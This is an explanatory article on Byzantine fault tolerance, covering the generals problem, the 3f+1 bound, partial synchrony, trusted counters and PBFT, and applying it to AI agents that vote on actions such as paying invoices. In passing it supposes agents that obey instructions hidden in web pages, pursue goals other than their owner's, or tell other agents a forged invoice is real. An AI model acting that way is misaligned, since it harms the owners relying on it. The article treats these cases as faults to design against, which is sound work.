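# Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Trust-Weighted Votes Among AI Agents

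## Replicated systems, faulty nodes and voting agents

Byzantine fault tolerance is the ability of a group of computers to keep acting as one correct system while some of them fail in arbitrary ways, including deliberate deception. Researchers at SRI International, a Californian research institute, formulated the problem in the late 1970s while working on fault-tolerant computers for NASA. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in which generals of a Byzantine army camped around an enemy city must agree on a common plan, although they can communicate only by messenger and some of them are traitors. Aircraft controls, replicated databases and some blockchains now rely on solutions to this problem.

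Since 2025, researchers have applied Byzantine fault tolerance to groups of AI agents, programs that choose and carry out actions toward a goal. The agents vote on what to do, and in many designs an agent's vote counts for more if it has a good record, reports high confidence or gives consistent answers. The underlying mathematics is old and well tested, but it is much less clear that it covers these new uses.

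### One service on several machines

A service that runs on one computer stops when that computer stops. *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (Schneider, 1990) describes the usual remedy, which is to run copies of the service on several machines that fail independently and coordinate the copies so that users see a single service. Each copy is called a node, or replica, and n is the number of nodes. The users, or the programs acting for them, are called clients and send requests to the nodes.

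The hard part is keeping the copies the same. Suppose every node holds a bank balance of £100, and two requests arrive at about the same time, one to deposit £50 and one to add 10% interest. A node that handles the deposit first ends with £165, while one that handles the interest first ends with £160. The balances now differ even though neither node has malfunctioned.

State machine replication is the standard solution. A state machine is a program with stored data (its state) and a set of commands that change the data or produce output. If all the nodes start in the same state and execute the same commands in the same order, they stay identical. Schneider splits the task into two requirements: every correct node must receive every request, and all correct nodes must process the requests in the same relative order. Most of a consensus protocol is there to produce that single ordered list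 of requests.

Nodes do not always need to process requests in the same order. In an election where each client can vote only once and a candidate needs votes from more than half of all clients to win, the nodes can count the votes in any order and still announce the same winner. The order can change the result if clients can vote twice or if the threshold is lowered to half.

This works only if the program is deterministic, meaning that the same command in the same state always has the same effect. Schneider gives the example of a controller that adjusts a valve or a motor according to a sensor. If each copy of the controller reads the sensor for itself, the copies read it at slightly different moments, get different numbers and end up in different states. To avoid this, one client reads the sensor and sends the number to all the copies as a request. A language model raises the same problem.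 It usually picks its words partly at random, so copies run separately on each node can't be expected to give the same answer. Instead, the model can produce its answer once, and the nodes can agree on that text as an input.

### Crashes and Byzantine faults

In a crash fault, a component stops working, much as a till goes unstaffed when a shop assistant goes home ill. In the version that Schneider calls fail-stop, the other components can detect that it has halted. Every output it produced before halting was correct, so one surviving node is enough to carry on the service.

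Suppose somebody organising a dinner tells half of the guests that it is on Friday and the other half that it is on Saturday. Each message is clear and plausible, so the guests can't see a problem unless they compare messages. This is a Byzantine fault, a term that covers any departure from the protocol, from a random error to a conspiracy among several nodes. The most damaging departure is equivocation, in which a node sends different things to different nodes in the same round.

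Many systems assume that equivocation will not happen. Lianza and Snook explain in *A Byzantine failure in the real world* that Raft, a widely used protocol for keeping databases consistent, treats each member as either available or unavailable, and assumes that it sends accurate information or none at all. They add that most general-purpose systems for managing groups of servers make the same assumption, because the simpler protocols run faster and are easier to get right. The assumption seems reasonable inside one company's data centre, but it is less reasonable where the members belong to different owners or an outsider can influence what a member sends.

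A Byzantine fault can also occur without malice. NASA's *System Agreement Failures* describes one that occurred on 13 May 2008, while a space shuttle was loading fuel. Four computers were supposed to compute the same results. One began to disagree with the other three, a second did so three seconds later, and the remaining two diverged during troubleshooting, so that no two of the four agreed. None of the computers was faulty. A diode had cracked in a unit that fed data to all four, which weakened some of the electrical pulses. Computers with more sensitive receivers still picked up pulses that the others missed, so the broken part was in effect sending different data to different computers. According to NASA's engineers, four computers could have tolerated this fault if the designers of the fault-handling software had allowed for faults of this kind.

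The theory counts faulty nodes, and that count is meaningful only if nodes fail independently. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999), which made these protocols fast enough for ordinary use, therefore recommends that each node run a different implementation of the service and a different operating system, with its own password and administrator. Otherwise a single bug or stolen password can compromise all the nodes at once. Agents that share a language model have much the same problem. When several agents make the same mistake for a shared reason, such as a common model or data source, the mistake is a correlated error.

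### Safety, liveness and late messages

Computer scientists classify the guarantees a system can provide as safety or liveness. Alpern and Schneider (1985) formalized the distinction in *Defining Liveness*. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, while a liveness property requires that some good thing eventually does. *A liveness example in TLA+* (2024), a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, illustrates both with the traffic lights at a road junction. Safety requires that the lights never show green in both directions at once, and liveness requires that a red light eventually turns green.

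A safety violation happens at a specific moment, and nothing that happens later can undo it. A liveness violation has no such moment because the required event might still happen, just as a driver at a red light can't tell whether the light is slow or stuck.

For a replicated system, safety means that no two correct nodes ever decide differently, and liveness means that the correct nodes eventually reach a decision. A system is safe in this sense even if it never decides anything, or if every node approves the same disastrous command. This meaning has little to do with "AI safety", so a proof of safety for a group of agents does not establish that their decisions are harmless.

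Liveness depends on timing. A synchronous system has known limits on how long a message can take and how far one processor can lag behind another, so a node that has not answered by the deadline must be faulty. An asynchronous system has no such limits, so the other nodes cannot tell a dead node from a slow one. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1982) proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that every protocol for agreeing on a yes or a no in an asynchronous system might run forever, even if only one process is faulty.

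Real networks are somewhere in between. Messages usually arrive promptly but are occasionally very late or lost. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) turned this into a precise assumption with two versions. In one, message delay has a limit, but nobody knows what it is. In the other, the limit is known but holds only from some unknown moment on, before which messages may arrive late or not at all.

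A protocol that works under the latter assumption stays safe however badly the network behaves, and needs the calm period only for liveness. If two correct nodes ever decide differently, they do so at a particular time, and up to that time a network that will settle later can behave exactly like one that never will. A protocol that is safe on every network that eventually settles must therefore be safe on every network.

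Castro and Liskov point out that earlier systems relied on prompt delivery for their correctness, so an attacker could delay the messages of healthy nodes until the others classified them as faulty and expelled them. Slowing a machine down is generally easier than breaking into it. An agent that calls a language model over the internet may answer in two seconds or in two minutes, so partial synchrony looks like the right assumption for agents too.

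### Signatures, the bound and the quorum

A digital signature is data, attached to a message, that only the sender could have produced. Lamport and colleagues require that nobody can forge a correct node's signature or alter what it signed without detection, and that anybody can check that a signature is authentic. Signatures make equivocation detectable. If a general signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for another, the lieutenants can compare the two messages and prove that the general is a traitor. A node that has collected enough signed votes can also show them to any other node as a certificate, which proves what the group decided. A signature establishes who sent a message, but not whether the message is true.

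*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, by Pease, Shostak and Lamport, showed that three processors cannot reach agreement without signatures if one of them is faulty. Before 1980, engineers had generally assumed that they could. In general, a system that must survive f Byzantine nodes needs at least 3f + 1 nodes to reach agreement, so with n nodes, f is at most (n − 1)/3, rounded down. Signatures remove this limit in a synchronous system, but Dwork and colleagues proved that it holds under partial synchrony even with signatures.

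In a system of n = 3f + 1 nodes, which can tolerate f faults, a correct node treats a decision as final only when it holds matching votes from a quorum of q = 2f + 1 nodes. A system of four nodes can therefore tolerate one fault and needs three votes, while a system of 100 nodes can tolerate 33 faults and needs 67 votes.

The literature also uses 2f + 1 for a number of machines, which causes some confusion. Schneider uses it for the number of nodes a system needs to keep correct outputs in the majority once all the nodes have the same inputs in the same order. Getting the same inputs to all the nodes in the same order takes more nodes, which is where 3f + 1 comes from.

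### Agents, and what people ask of their votes

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text in reply to text. To make an agent, a developer connects the model to tools and runs it in a loop. The model proposes an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes agents as systems that can "plan, reason, and use tools to accomplish real-world tasks". Agents already work unattended for hours, write and debug code, manage email and shop for goods, according to the announcement quoted in CDO Magazine's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative to Advance Secure, Interoperable Adoption* (2026).

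An agent with access to a bank account can do harm by making a mistake, following instructions that a stranger has hidden in a web page, or pursuing something other than what its owner meant. One possible safeguard is to run several agents and act only when enough of them agree. This resembles the remedy that worked for unreliable computers, but whether it is the same remedy depends on the purpose of the vote.

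Suppose four AI agents handle a company's payments and vote on a £40,000 invoice. The company may want the vote to do any of three different jobs. It may want all four agents to record the same decision, so that one does not pay the invoice while another files it as rejected. It may want to find out whether the invoice is genuine. Or it may want the vote to authorise payment, so that no money moves until three of the four approve. A single vote can look as if it does all three.

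The classical theory guarantees only that non-faulty nodes reach the same decision. Lamport and colleagues also wanted to guarantee that a few traitors could not make the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but they found this hard to formalise because it "requires saying precisely what a bad plan is", and they did not try. They argued instead that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case "neither decision could be called bad". That is reasonable when competent generals disagree about whether to attack or retreat, but not when the question has a correct answer, such as whether an invoice is forged. If honest agents divide evenly on that question, half of them are wrong, and a single faulty agent can tip the vote to the wrong answer.

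Replicated computers get right answers by voting because correct copies of a deterministic program, given the same input, all produce the same output, and that output is right in the sense that it is what the program specifies. Agents have no such specification for a question like "is this invoice genuine?", and an agent can follow the voting protocol faultlessly and still be mistaken. Even for computers, the guarantee does not cover the input. Lamport and colleagues warn that a faulty sensor may supply meaningless values, in which case their algorithms ensure only that all the processors use the same meaningless value. For a missile defence system, they advised installing several radars as well as several computers.

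Some consensus protocols tie the outcome to what the nodes believed beforehand. Dwork and colleagues study a version of the problem in which nodes that all start with the same value must decide on that value. This requirement stops a protocol from producing agreement by always answering "no". It also means that if all four agents in a system mistake a forged invoice for a genuine one, a protocol working as designed will have them agree to pay it.

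Authorisation is a separate matter from agreement. Castro and Liskov note that a faulty client can write garbage into a shared file, and that the correct nodes will all store the same garbage. To limit the damage, they add access control, so that the service identifies the client and refuses any request the client has no right to make. The agreement protocol ensures that every node applies the same list of rights, and that all the nodes apply an administrator's withdrawal of a right consistently, but somebody still has to write the list. A rule that three agents out of four must approve a payment can work in the same way, but its authority comes from the company that adopted it, and there is no special reason to require three approvals unless the company has reason to think that at most one of the four agents will go wrong.

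The nine cases that follow test how far the guarantee holds. The earliest contain the proof of the one-third bound and the derivation of the quorum. The next cover systems in which some nodes' votes carry more weight, including what replaces a simple count of nodes and who sets the weights. The rest concern language models. They examine whether trust, confidence or coherence is a sound basis for giving a vote more weight, whether one design can really tolerate six faulty agents in seven, whether models can run an agreement protocol themselves, and how reliable a quorum of honest agents is when they share errors or form coalitions.

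## Three generals and four: why fewer than a third may be faulty

In 1973, according to SRI's *Software implemented fault tolerance*, NASA asked SRI to build an experimental computer that could run an airplane's safety-critical functions. Airliners already carried computers, but the crew could take over if one failed. NASA was now studying aircraft that would save fuel by flying with much smaller stability margins, and these would need their computers to fly safely. *SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978) describes the machine SRI designed, which was named for Software Implemented Fault Tolerance. Several ordinary processors run each critical task, and any processor that needs the result takes a vote on their outputs, usually two out of three.

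The processors also had to keep their clocks synchronized. The traditional method uses three clocks, each of which reads the other two and sets itself to the median of the three values. This tolerates one broken clock if that clock shows the same time to both of the others, because the median is then either a good clock's value or something between two good values. But a broken clock may show different times to different readers. Suppose clock A reads two seconds past noon and clock B reads exactly noon, while the broken clock C shows A three seconds past noon and shows B one second before noon. A and B are each already at the median of the values they see, so neither adjusts, and they drift apart until the system fails.

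A badly degraded electrical pulse can have this effect, much like the weakened pulses on the space shuttle. Such a fault would be rare, but Wensley and colleagues refused to ignore any fault whose probability they could not quantify, "regardless of how implausible" it seemed. They were also aiming for failure rates too low to measure by testing, so they needed a proof. They reported that no method can synchronise three clocks if one may behave arbitrarily, and that they had found a method for four.

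Lamport recalls in a note on the paper by Pease and colleagues that Robert Shostak found the solution for four processors and proved that three are too few, and that Marshall Pease then extended the solution to any number of faults. Lamport contributed a version that uses signatures. He also framed the problem as a story about generals because, as he explains in a note on the later paper by Lamport and colleagues, a problem about philosophers sitting round a dinner table, which he considered less important, had become famous for its story.

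### Why three generals are too few

Each general has an opinion about whether to attack. If all the loyal generals end up with the same list of opinions and apply the same rule to it, they will choose the same plan. Lamport and colleagues therefore concentrate on how one general, the commander, can send a value to the others, the lieutenants. The generals take turns as commander until everybody's opinion is on the list. Each turn must satisfy two conditions:

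- **Agreement:** all loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- **Obedience:** if the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

The messages are "oral", meaning that a general can lie, including about what another general told him. But every message arrives unaltered, the recipient knows who sent it, and he notices if an expected message is missing.

Suppose there is a commander with two lieutenants, and one of the three is a traitor. The commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports that he was ordered to retreat. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 must attack. If the commander is the traitor, Lieutenant 1 must do whatever Lieutenant 2 does. Lieutenant 1 can't tell which is true, and he must not disobey a loyal commander, so he has to attack in both cases. By the same reasoning, a lieutenant ordered to retreat must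 retreat, whatever the other lieutenant reports. A traitorous commander can therefore make the two loyal lieutenants act differently by ordering one to attack and the other to retreat.

| Traitor | What Lieutenant 1 hears | What Lieutenant 2 hears | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 2 | "attack" from the commander, "he said retreat" from Lieutenant 2 | (traitor) | Lieutenant 1 must attack |
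| Lieutenant 1 | (traitor) | "retreat" from the commander, "he said attack" from Lieutenant 1 | Lieutenant 2 must retreat |
| Commander | "attack" from the commander, "he said retreat" from Lieutenant 2 | "retreat" from the commander, "he said attack" from Lieutenant 1 | Lieutenant 1 attacks, Lieutenant 2 retreats, and agreement fails |

Lamport and colleagues advise readers to be "very suspicious" of informal arguments like this one, because they had seen equally plausible proofs of false results. For example, this argument leaves open whether the generals might reach agreement by exchanging more rounds of messages. Pease and colleagues proved that they cannot, even with infinitely many rounds.

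The proof specifies what each possible traitor sends. If Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, he sends Lieutenant 1 what a loyal Lieutenant 2 would send under a traitorous commander. A traitorous Lieutenant 1 does the same to Lieutenant 2. A traitorous commander sends Lieutenant 1 what a loyal commander who had ordered an attack would send, and sends Lieutenant 2 what a loyal commander who had ordered a retreat would send. Each message depends only on earlier ones, so these rules determine every message, round by round. However many rounds there are, a loyal lieutenant can't tell whether the traitor is the commander or the other lieutenant.

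Lamport and colleagues show that rough agreement, which is all that clocks need, is just as hard as exact agreement. Suppose three generals, one of them a traitor, could agree on a time of attack to within ten minutes. They could then use the same method to agree on whether to attack or retreat. The commander sends "1:00" to mean attack and "2:00" to mean retreat. A lieutenant who ends up with 1:10 or earlier attacks, and one who ends up with 1:50 or later retreats. A lieutenant whose time falls in between asks the other lieutenant what he decided and copies him, or retreats if the other is undecided too. Two loyal lieutenants have times at most ten minutes apart, so one can't decide to attack while the other decides to retreat. This method would solve the original problem, which is impossible for three generals with one traitor, so rough agreement is impossible for them too.

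### From three generals to any number

The result for three generals also rules out a protocol for any larger army in which a third or more are traitors. Suppose a protocol let six generals tolerate two traitors. Three generals could use it by playing two parts each, with the real commander playing the commander and one of the lieutenants. If one of the three is a traitor, he controls only two of the six parts, which the protocol can tolerate. The parts that the loyal generals play will therefore satisfy both conditions, and each loyal general can do what his own parts decide. Three generals would then have tolerated a traitor, which is impossible, so no such protocol for six generals exists.

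The same argument works for any n up to 3f. The n generals can be divided into three groups of at most f, with each of three real generals acting out one group. One real traitor then accounts for at most f traitors in the larger army. A system that must survive f traitors therefore needs at least 3f + 1 generals.

Lamport and colleagues call the larger army Albanian to distinguish it from the Byzantine generals who simulate it. The paper was originally about Albanian generals. Lamport had picked Albania because it was so closed that he thought no Albanian would be around to object, but his colleague Jack Goldberg pointed out that some Albanians lived elsewhere.

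### Four generals and nine messages

With four generals and at most one traitor, a simple procedure works:

1. The commander sends an order to each of the three lieutenants.
2. Each lieutenant tells the other two what order he received.
3. Each lieutenant now has three orders, one from the commander and two that the other lieutenants reported, and he obeys the majority. A missing message counts as "retreat".

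This takes three messages in step 1 and six in step 2. Suppose first that the commander is a traitor who tells Lieutenant 1 to attack and the other two to retreat. Each column of the table lists everything one lieutenant receives.

| Commander is the traitor | Lieutenant 1 | Lieutenant 2 | Lieutenant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order from the commander | attack | retreat | retreat |
| Report from Lieutenant 1 | – | attack | attack |
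| Report from Lieutenant 2 | retreat | – | retreat |
| Report from Lieutenant 3 | retreat | retreat | – |
| Majority | **retreat** | **retreat** | **retreat** |

If the commander is the one traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and report his orders honestly. Whatever orders he sends, they vote on the same three values and reach the same result.

Now suppose that the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but Lieutenant 3 is a traitor who reports an order to retreat.

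| Lieutenant 3 is the traitor | Lieutenant 1 | Lieutenant 2 | Lieutenant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order from the commander | attack | attack | attack |
| Report from Lieutenant 1 | – | attack | attack |
| Report from Lieutenant 2 | attack | – | attack |
| Report from Lieutenant 3 | retreat | retreat | – |
| Majority | **attack** | **attack** | (traitor) |

With four generals, each loyal lieutenant has an honest order and an honest report to outvote one false report. With only three, he would have just the order and one report, so a lying lieutenant could produce a tie. If a tie means "retreat", the loyal lieutenant would then disobey a loyal commander who had ordered an attack.

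The generals don't need to work out who the traitor is, and often they can't. When the commander is the traitor, Lieutenant 2 hears "retreat" twice and "attack" once. He can't tell whether the commander sent conflicting orders or Lieutenant 1 made one up, but he still gets the right answer.

To handle more traitors, Lamport and colleagues apply the procedure recursively. Each lieutenant passes on his order by acting as commander in a smaller version of the algorithm that leaves out the original commander and allows for one fewer traitor. If the original commander is a traitor, at most f − 1 traitors remain among at least 3f lieutenants, so the smaller version works and all the loyal lieutenants get the same list. If the original commander is loyal, all f traitors may be among the lieutenants. Each layer of relaying leaves out one more general, but the smallest group that votes still has at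 least 2f + 1 lieutenants, so most of them are loyal.

This takes f + 1 rounds of messages, and Lamport and colleagues cite a proof by Fischer and Lynch that no solution can be guaranteed to finish in fewer. The number of messages grows much faster. Four generals send 9 messages to pass on one order, seven guarding against two traitors send 156, and ten guarding against three send 3,609. A hundred generals guarding against 33 traitors would need more than 10^65 if they sent every message separately. The algorithm shows that 3f + 1 nodes are enough, but it needs too many messages to be practical on a large system.

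### How many faults n nodes can tolerate

Designers usually know how many nodes they have and want to know how many faults the system can tolerate. Rearranging n ≥ 3f + 1 gives the limit from the last section, floor((n − 1)/3), which is (n − 1)/3 rounded down.

| Nodes (n) | (n − 1)/3 | Faults tolerated (f) | Share of nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| 6 | 1.67 | 1 | 17% |
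| 7 | 2 | 2 | 29% |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 30% |
| 100 | 33 | 33 | 33% |

The tolerance goes up only at 4, 7, 10 nodes and so on. Going from four nodes to six doesn't raise the tolerance, and it can make the system less reliable because there are two more nodes to go wrong. Suppose each node independently has a 5% chance of being faulty. The chance that two or more are faulty, which is too many for either system, is about 1.4% with four nodes and 3.3% with six. A seventh node raises the tolerance to two, and the chance of exceeding it drops to about 0.4%. An organisation that runs four agents and wants a safer vote should add three more or none. These figures depend on the nodes failing independently, which is doubtful for agents that share a language model.

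The share of faulty nodes a system can tolerate approaches a third as the system grows but never reaches it. For seven nodes the limit is two, although the designers in a later case claim to tolerate six faulty agents out of seven.

### Signatures and deadlines

The proof for three generals depends on a lieutenant reporting an order that the commander never gave. If the commander signs his orders and nobody can forge his signature, a lieutenant can't do this. He can only pass on the real order or keep quiet, and neither does any harm, because the other lieutenant has his own signed copy.

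A traitorous commander can still sign conflicting orders, but the two lieutenants expose him by comparing the orders they received. Both then have the same two orders and apply a rule they agreed on in advance, such as retreating if the orders conflict.

With more traitors, a lieutenant who receives a new order adds his own signature and sends it on, for up to f + 1 rounds in all. The extra rounds stop traitors from holding an order back and revealing it to only one loyal lieutenant at the last moment, when he has no time to tell the others. An order that arrives in the last round must carry the signatures of f lieutenants. If the commander is a traitor, at most f − 1 of the lieutenants are, so at least one signer is loyal and has already sent the order to everybody else.

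The method works for any number of traitors, but it guarantees only that the loyal lieutenants agree on one commander's order. It doesn't stop a majority of traitors from winning the vote that follows. Ben-David and Nayak (2021), in *Classifying Trusted Hardware via Unidirectional Communication*, distinguish weak agreement from strong agreement, in which the outcome must be a correct node's input. Strong agreement needs a majority of correct nodes, or n ≥ 2f + 1, even with signatures and known delays.

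The signature method also needs a deadline, because each lieutenant has to know when no more orders are coming. Lamport and colleagues calculate it from μ, the longest time a node needs to produce and deliver a message, and τ, the largest difference between two correct clocks. A node waits for a message with k signatures until k(μ + τ) after the start. If μ is unknown, the node can't work out when to stop waiting.

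### Why the third comes back when messages can be late

Signatures no longer help under partial synchrony, as Dwork and colleagues proved with an argument about a divided network. Suppose that n is at most 3f, and divide the nodes into three groups, P, Q and R, with at most f nodes in each. They are voting on whether to pay an invoice. Now consider three situations:

- **R is dead, and every node starts with "no".** The protocol is supposed to survive f faults, so P and Q must eventually decide without R. They have to decide "no", because R might be alive and merely slow. In that case no node would be faulty and all of them would have started with "no", which makes "no" the only permitted answer.
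- **P is dead, and every node starts with "yes".** By the same reasoning, Q and R decide "yes".
- **Q is faulty, P starts with "no" and R starts with "yes".** The network delays every message between P and R. Q behaves towards P as if it had started with "no" and had heard nothing from R, and it behaves towards R as if it had started with "yes" and had heard nothing from P.

When Q is faulty, P receives the same messages it would receive if R were dead, so P decides "no". R receives the same messages it would receive if P were dead, so R decides "yes". The two groups of correct nodes have made opposite decisions, and the company has both paid and rejected the invoice.

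Q signed both stories with its own signature, so it forged nothing. P and R could expose Q by comparing messages, just as the two lieutenants did, but the messages arrive too late. P cannot wait for R, because R may really be dead, and then P would wait forever.

If nodes can crash but never lie, no Q can send conflicting messages. The argument then works only with two groups that can't communicate, each of which assumes the other has crashed. That rules out n ≤ 2f, and Dwork and colleagues give a protocol that works with 2f + 1 nodes. Their results for agreement are summarised below.

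| Nodes needed to survive f faults | Known limit on delays | Partial synchrony |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes only | no minimum ratio | 2f + 1 |
| Byzantine faults, with signatures | no minimum ratio | 3f + 1 |
| Byzantine faults, without signatures | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 |

In a fully asynchronous system, adding nodes doesn't help, because one crash can keep a protocol from ever finishing. To prove this, Fischer and colleagues show that some starting position leaves both outcomes open, and that some timing of deliveries always keeps them open even though every message arrives. The theorem applies to nodes that follow fixed rules and must be certain to finish. Fischer and colleagues note that a protocol might instead be required to finish only with probability 1, and protocols that make random choices can do this.

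### Hardware that prevents equivocation

The divided-network argument depends on Q telling P one thing and R another. If something prevented this, the system would need fewer nodes. According to *uBFT* (2022), 2f + 1 nodes are then enough, the same number as for crashes, if the nodes can also forward signed messages for others to check.

The usual way to stop equivocation is to give each node a small trusted component that contains a counter. Every outgoing message must go through the component, which attaches the next number, never reusing one, and signs the result. The other nodes accept a sender's messages only in numerical order, with no gaps. Q therefore can't send P and R different messages numbered 1. If it sends number 1 to P and number 2 to R, R notices the gap and waits for number 1. Q can still lie, but it has to tell every node the same lie. According to *Vivisecting the Dissection*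 (2023), the first system to use a trusted component to reduce the number of nodes to 2f + 1 dates from 2004. Later designs did this with a single counter per node.

A current example is *Fides* (Xie, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a protocol for replicated databases and blockchains. It runs on 2f + 1 machines, so it can tolerate any minority of faulty ones. With seven machines, it can tolerate three faults instead of two. The counter sits inside an enclave, a part of an Intel processor that is meant to stay secure even if an attacker controls the rest of the machine. Fides needs no assumption about how long messages take, and it gets around the theorem of Fischer and colleagues by using random numbers that the enclaves generate. In Xie and colleagues' tests, it processed up to 400,000 transactions per second between distant sites and 810,000 on a local network, more than any of the eight protocols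 they compared it with.

In protocols of this family, every node publishes a block of transactions in each round and links it to blocks from the round before. Because Fides uses fewer machines, it requires only f + 1 links, where earlier designs required 2f + 1. Two sets of links may then have only one honest node in common, and an attacker who controls message timing could stall the system by repeatedly delaying that node. Xie and colleagues solved this by grouping the rounds differently. They proved that three rounds per group are enough to keep the system moving, but that four are needed to avoid long waits that can grow with the number of faults.

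The gain in tolerance depends on the assumption that no enclave ever fails. Xie and colleagues let the attacker control everything on up to f machines except the enclaves. They exclude most known attacks on enclaves, arguing that patches and other defences can deal with them. One of these attacks, called rollback, returns an enclave to an earlier state. If that reset the counter, the machine could reuse a number and equivocate again. All the machines also use the same kind of enclave, so a flaw in its design could cause correlated errors in all of them. Fides replaces the assumption that fewer than a third of the machines are bad with the assumption that fewer than half are bad and all the enclaves are good, which may well be a sensible trade for a database.

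The trade also applies only to weak agreement. Ben-David and Nayak point out that strong agreement still requires more than 3f nodes unless message delays have a known limit, even if the nodes have trusted hardware. With 2f + 1 nodes, a node can't safely wait for more than f + 1 votes, because the other f nodes may be dead. Of the votes it receives, f may come from faulty nodes, which leaves only one honest vote. With 3f + 1 nodes, it can wait for 2f + 1 votes, and the honest ones are sure to outnumber the rest. This matters for agents that vote on whether an invoice is genuine, because the company wants the answer to come from the agents that are working properly. A trusted counter would stop a compromised agent from telling other agents different things, but not from telling them all that a forged invoice is real.

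## Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance: the quorum of 2f+1

The generals' algorithm works only if message delays have a known limit, and it needs far too many messages for a large group. Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance (PBFT), developed by Castro and Liskov, avoids both problems without trusted hardware. It runs on 3f + 1 nodes connected by an ordinary network, which may delay, lose, duplicate or reorder messages. They tested it as a file server on four machines, which can tolerate one Byzantine fault, and expected that level of tolerance to be enough for most applications.

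One node is the leader, which decides the order of requests, and the others are backups. The nodes take turns leading, from node 0 through node 3 and then back to node 0. Each leader's period in charge is called a view. Most of the protocol deals with the possibility that the leader is the faulty node.

### From request to reply

Suppose that four nodes keep a company's payment records, and a clerk's computer (the client) asks them to pay an invoice.

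1. Request: the client signs the request, adds a timestamp and sends it to the leader.
2. Pre-prepare: the leader gives the request a sequence number, say 8, and announces this to the backups. A backup rejects the announcement if it has already accepted a different request as number 8 in the same view.
3. Prepare: each backup that accepts the announcement tells all the other nodes. A node is "prepared" when it has the leader's announcement and matching messages from 2f backups, so that 2f + 1 nodes support the same request as number 8. With four nodes, that means three.
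4. Commit: each prepared node tells all the others that it is prepared. When a node has 2f + 1 of these messages, including its own, and has executed requests 1 to 7, it executes number 8.
5. Reply: each node sends its result straight to the client, which accepts a result once f + 1 nodes have sent the same one.

The client's signature stops a faulty leader from inventing or altering a request, and the timestamp stops the nodes from executing it twice. If the client gets no reply for a while, it sends the same request to every node. Any node that has already executed the request matches the timestamp and resends its earlier reply. Otherwise, a client that retried after losing a reply might pay the invoice twice.

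The prepare step stops a leader from giving one number to two requests. Suppose one clerk asks to pay the invoice and another asks to reject it. A faulty leader announces the payment as number 8 to node 1, and the rejection as number 8 to nodes 2 and 3. The rejection then has three supporters, counting the leader, and can go ahead, while the payment has only two. Any two groups of three nodes out of four share at least two nodes. At least one of those is honest, and an honest node never supports two requests for the same number in the same view.

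The commit step protects a decision when the leader changes. One node may be prepared before any other. If it paid the invoice at once and then lost its connection, the other three might move to a new leader and give number 8 to a different request. A node therefore waits until 2f + 1 nodes have reported that they are prepared. At least f + 1 of those nodes are honest. The next leader must hear from 2f + 1 nodes before it can start. Together, the two groups of f + 1 and 2f + 1 have one more member than the total of 3f + 1 nodes, so at least one honest node belongs to both and passes the decision on.

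The client waits for f + 1 matching replies because up to f nodes may send false replies. With four nodes, f is 1, so a single reply could be false, but at least one of two matching replies comes from an honest node, which replies only after the commit step. The client doesn't need 2f + 1 replies because the nodes have already agreed on the order of requests.

Honest replies match only if the service is deterministic. When a request needs a value that the nodes can't all calculate identically, such as the current time, the leader can propose one. A faulty leader might propose the same wrong value to every node, so Castro and Liskov require that each node be able to check the value against its stored data. A node can check that a proposed time is later than the previous one, but it has no comparable check for a language model's opinion that an invoice is genuine.

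Castro and Liskov also describe a step in which the leader collects values from 2f + 1 nodes, and every node applies the same rule to them, such as taking the median. At most f of the values come from faulty nodes, so the median always falls within the range of the honest values. This could work for agents that estimate the probability of fraud, but not for ones that write a paragraph about it.

### Replacing the leader

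A faulty leader can also halt the system by doing nothing. Each backup therefore starts a timer when it receives a request. If the timer runs out before the request is executed, the backup stops taking part in the current view and asks for the next leader. Its message lists the requests it has recently prepared and includes the signed messages that prove they were prepared.

The next leader collects these messages from 2f + 1 nodes, counting itself, and sends them all to the backups with a plan for restarting. If a message proves that some node prepared a request as number 8, the plan must keep that request as number 8. If the messages contain more than one such request, the plan uses the one from the latest view. If they contain none, the plan fills number 8 with a request that does nothing. The backups work out the plan from the same messages and reject the leader if its plan differs, so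 a new leader can't drop a payment that a node has already made.

A slow network can also trigger a change of leader when no node is faulty. The nodes double the time limit after each failed attempt, so it eventually becomes long enough. Faulty nodes can't keep removing good leaders on their own, because a change takes requests from at least f + 1 nodes. At most f leaders in a row can be faulty. If the nodes were agents waiting for a language model, too short a time limit would only waste time on needless changes of leader.

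### The cost of agreement

For each request, the n nodes send n − 1 messages in the pre-prepare step, (n − 1)² in the prepare step and n(n − 1) in the commit step, for a total of 2n(n − 1). Four nodes send 24 messages, and a hundred nodes send 19,800. With a hundred nodes, the generals' algorithm takes more than 10^65 messages.

An operation that did nothing took 3.35 milliseconds on Castro and Liskov's four workstations, compared with 0.82 milliseconds on a single machine without replication. This 309% overhead is the worst case, because the machines had no real work to do. In a more realistic test of copying, reading and compiling program files, the replicated file server took 64.5 seconds, which was 26% longer than the same server without replication and only 3% longer than the standard file server supplied with the operating system. The 26% figure is the better measure of the overhead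 of fault tolerance, because the standard server had to write some changes to disk before replying, while the replicated one relied on its other copies to preserve them.

Much of the speed came from avoiding digital signatures. Nodes authenticated most messages with short codes based on secret keys shared by each pair of nodes. A code took about 10 microseconds to compute, and a signature took 43 milliseconds. Only the node that shares the key can check a code, so nodes still signed messages about a change of leader, which other nodes must be able to check. The measurements cover only normal operation, because Castro and Liskov had not yet implemented leader changes in the software they tested.

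For a small group of AI agents, a few milliseconds hardly matter when each call to a language model takes seconds. Paying four agents to do the work of one matters much more. PBFT also does not keep data secret. Any faulty node can leak the data it holds, so four agents that read the same invoices give an attacker four places to steal them from.

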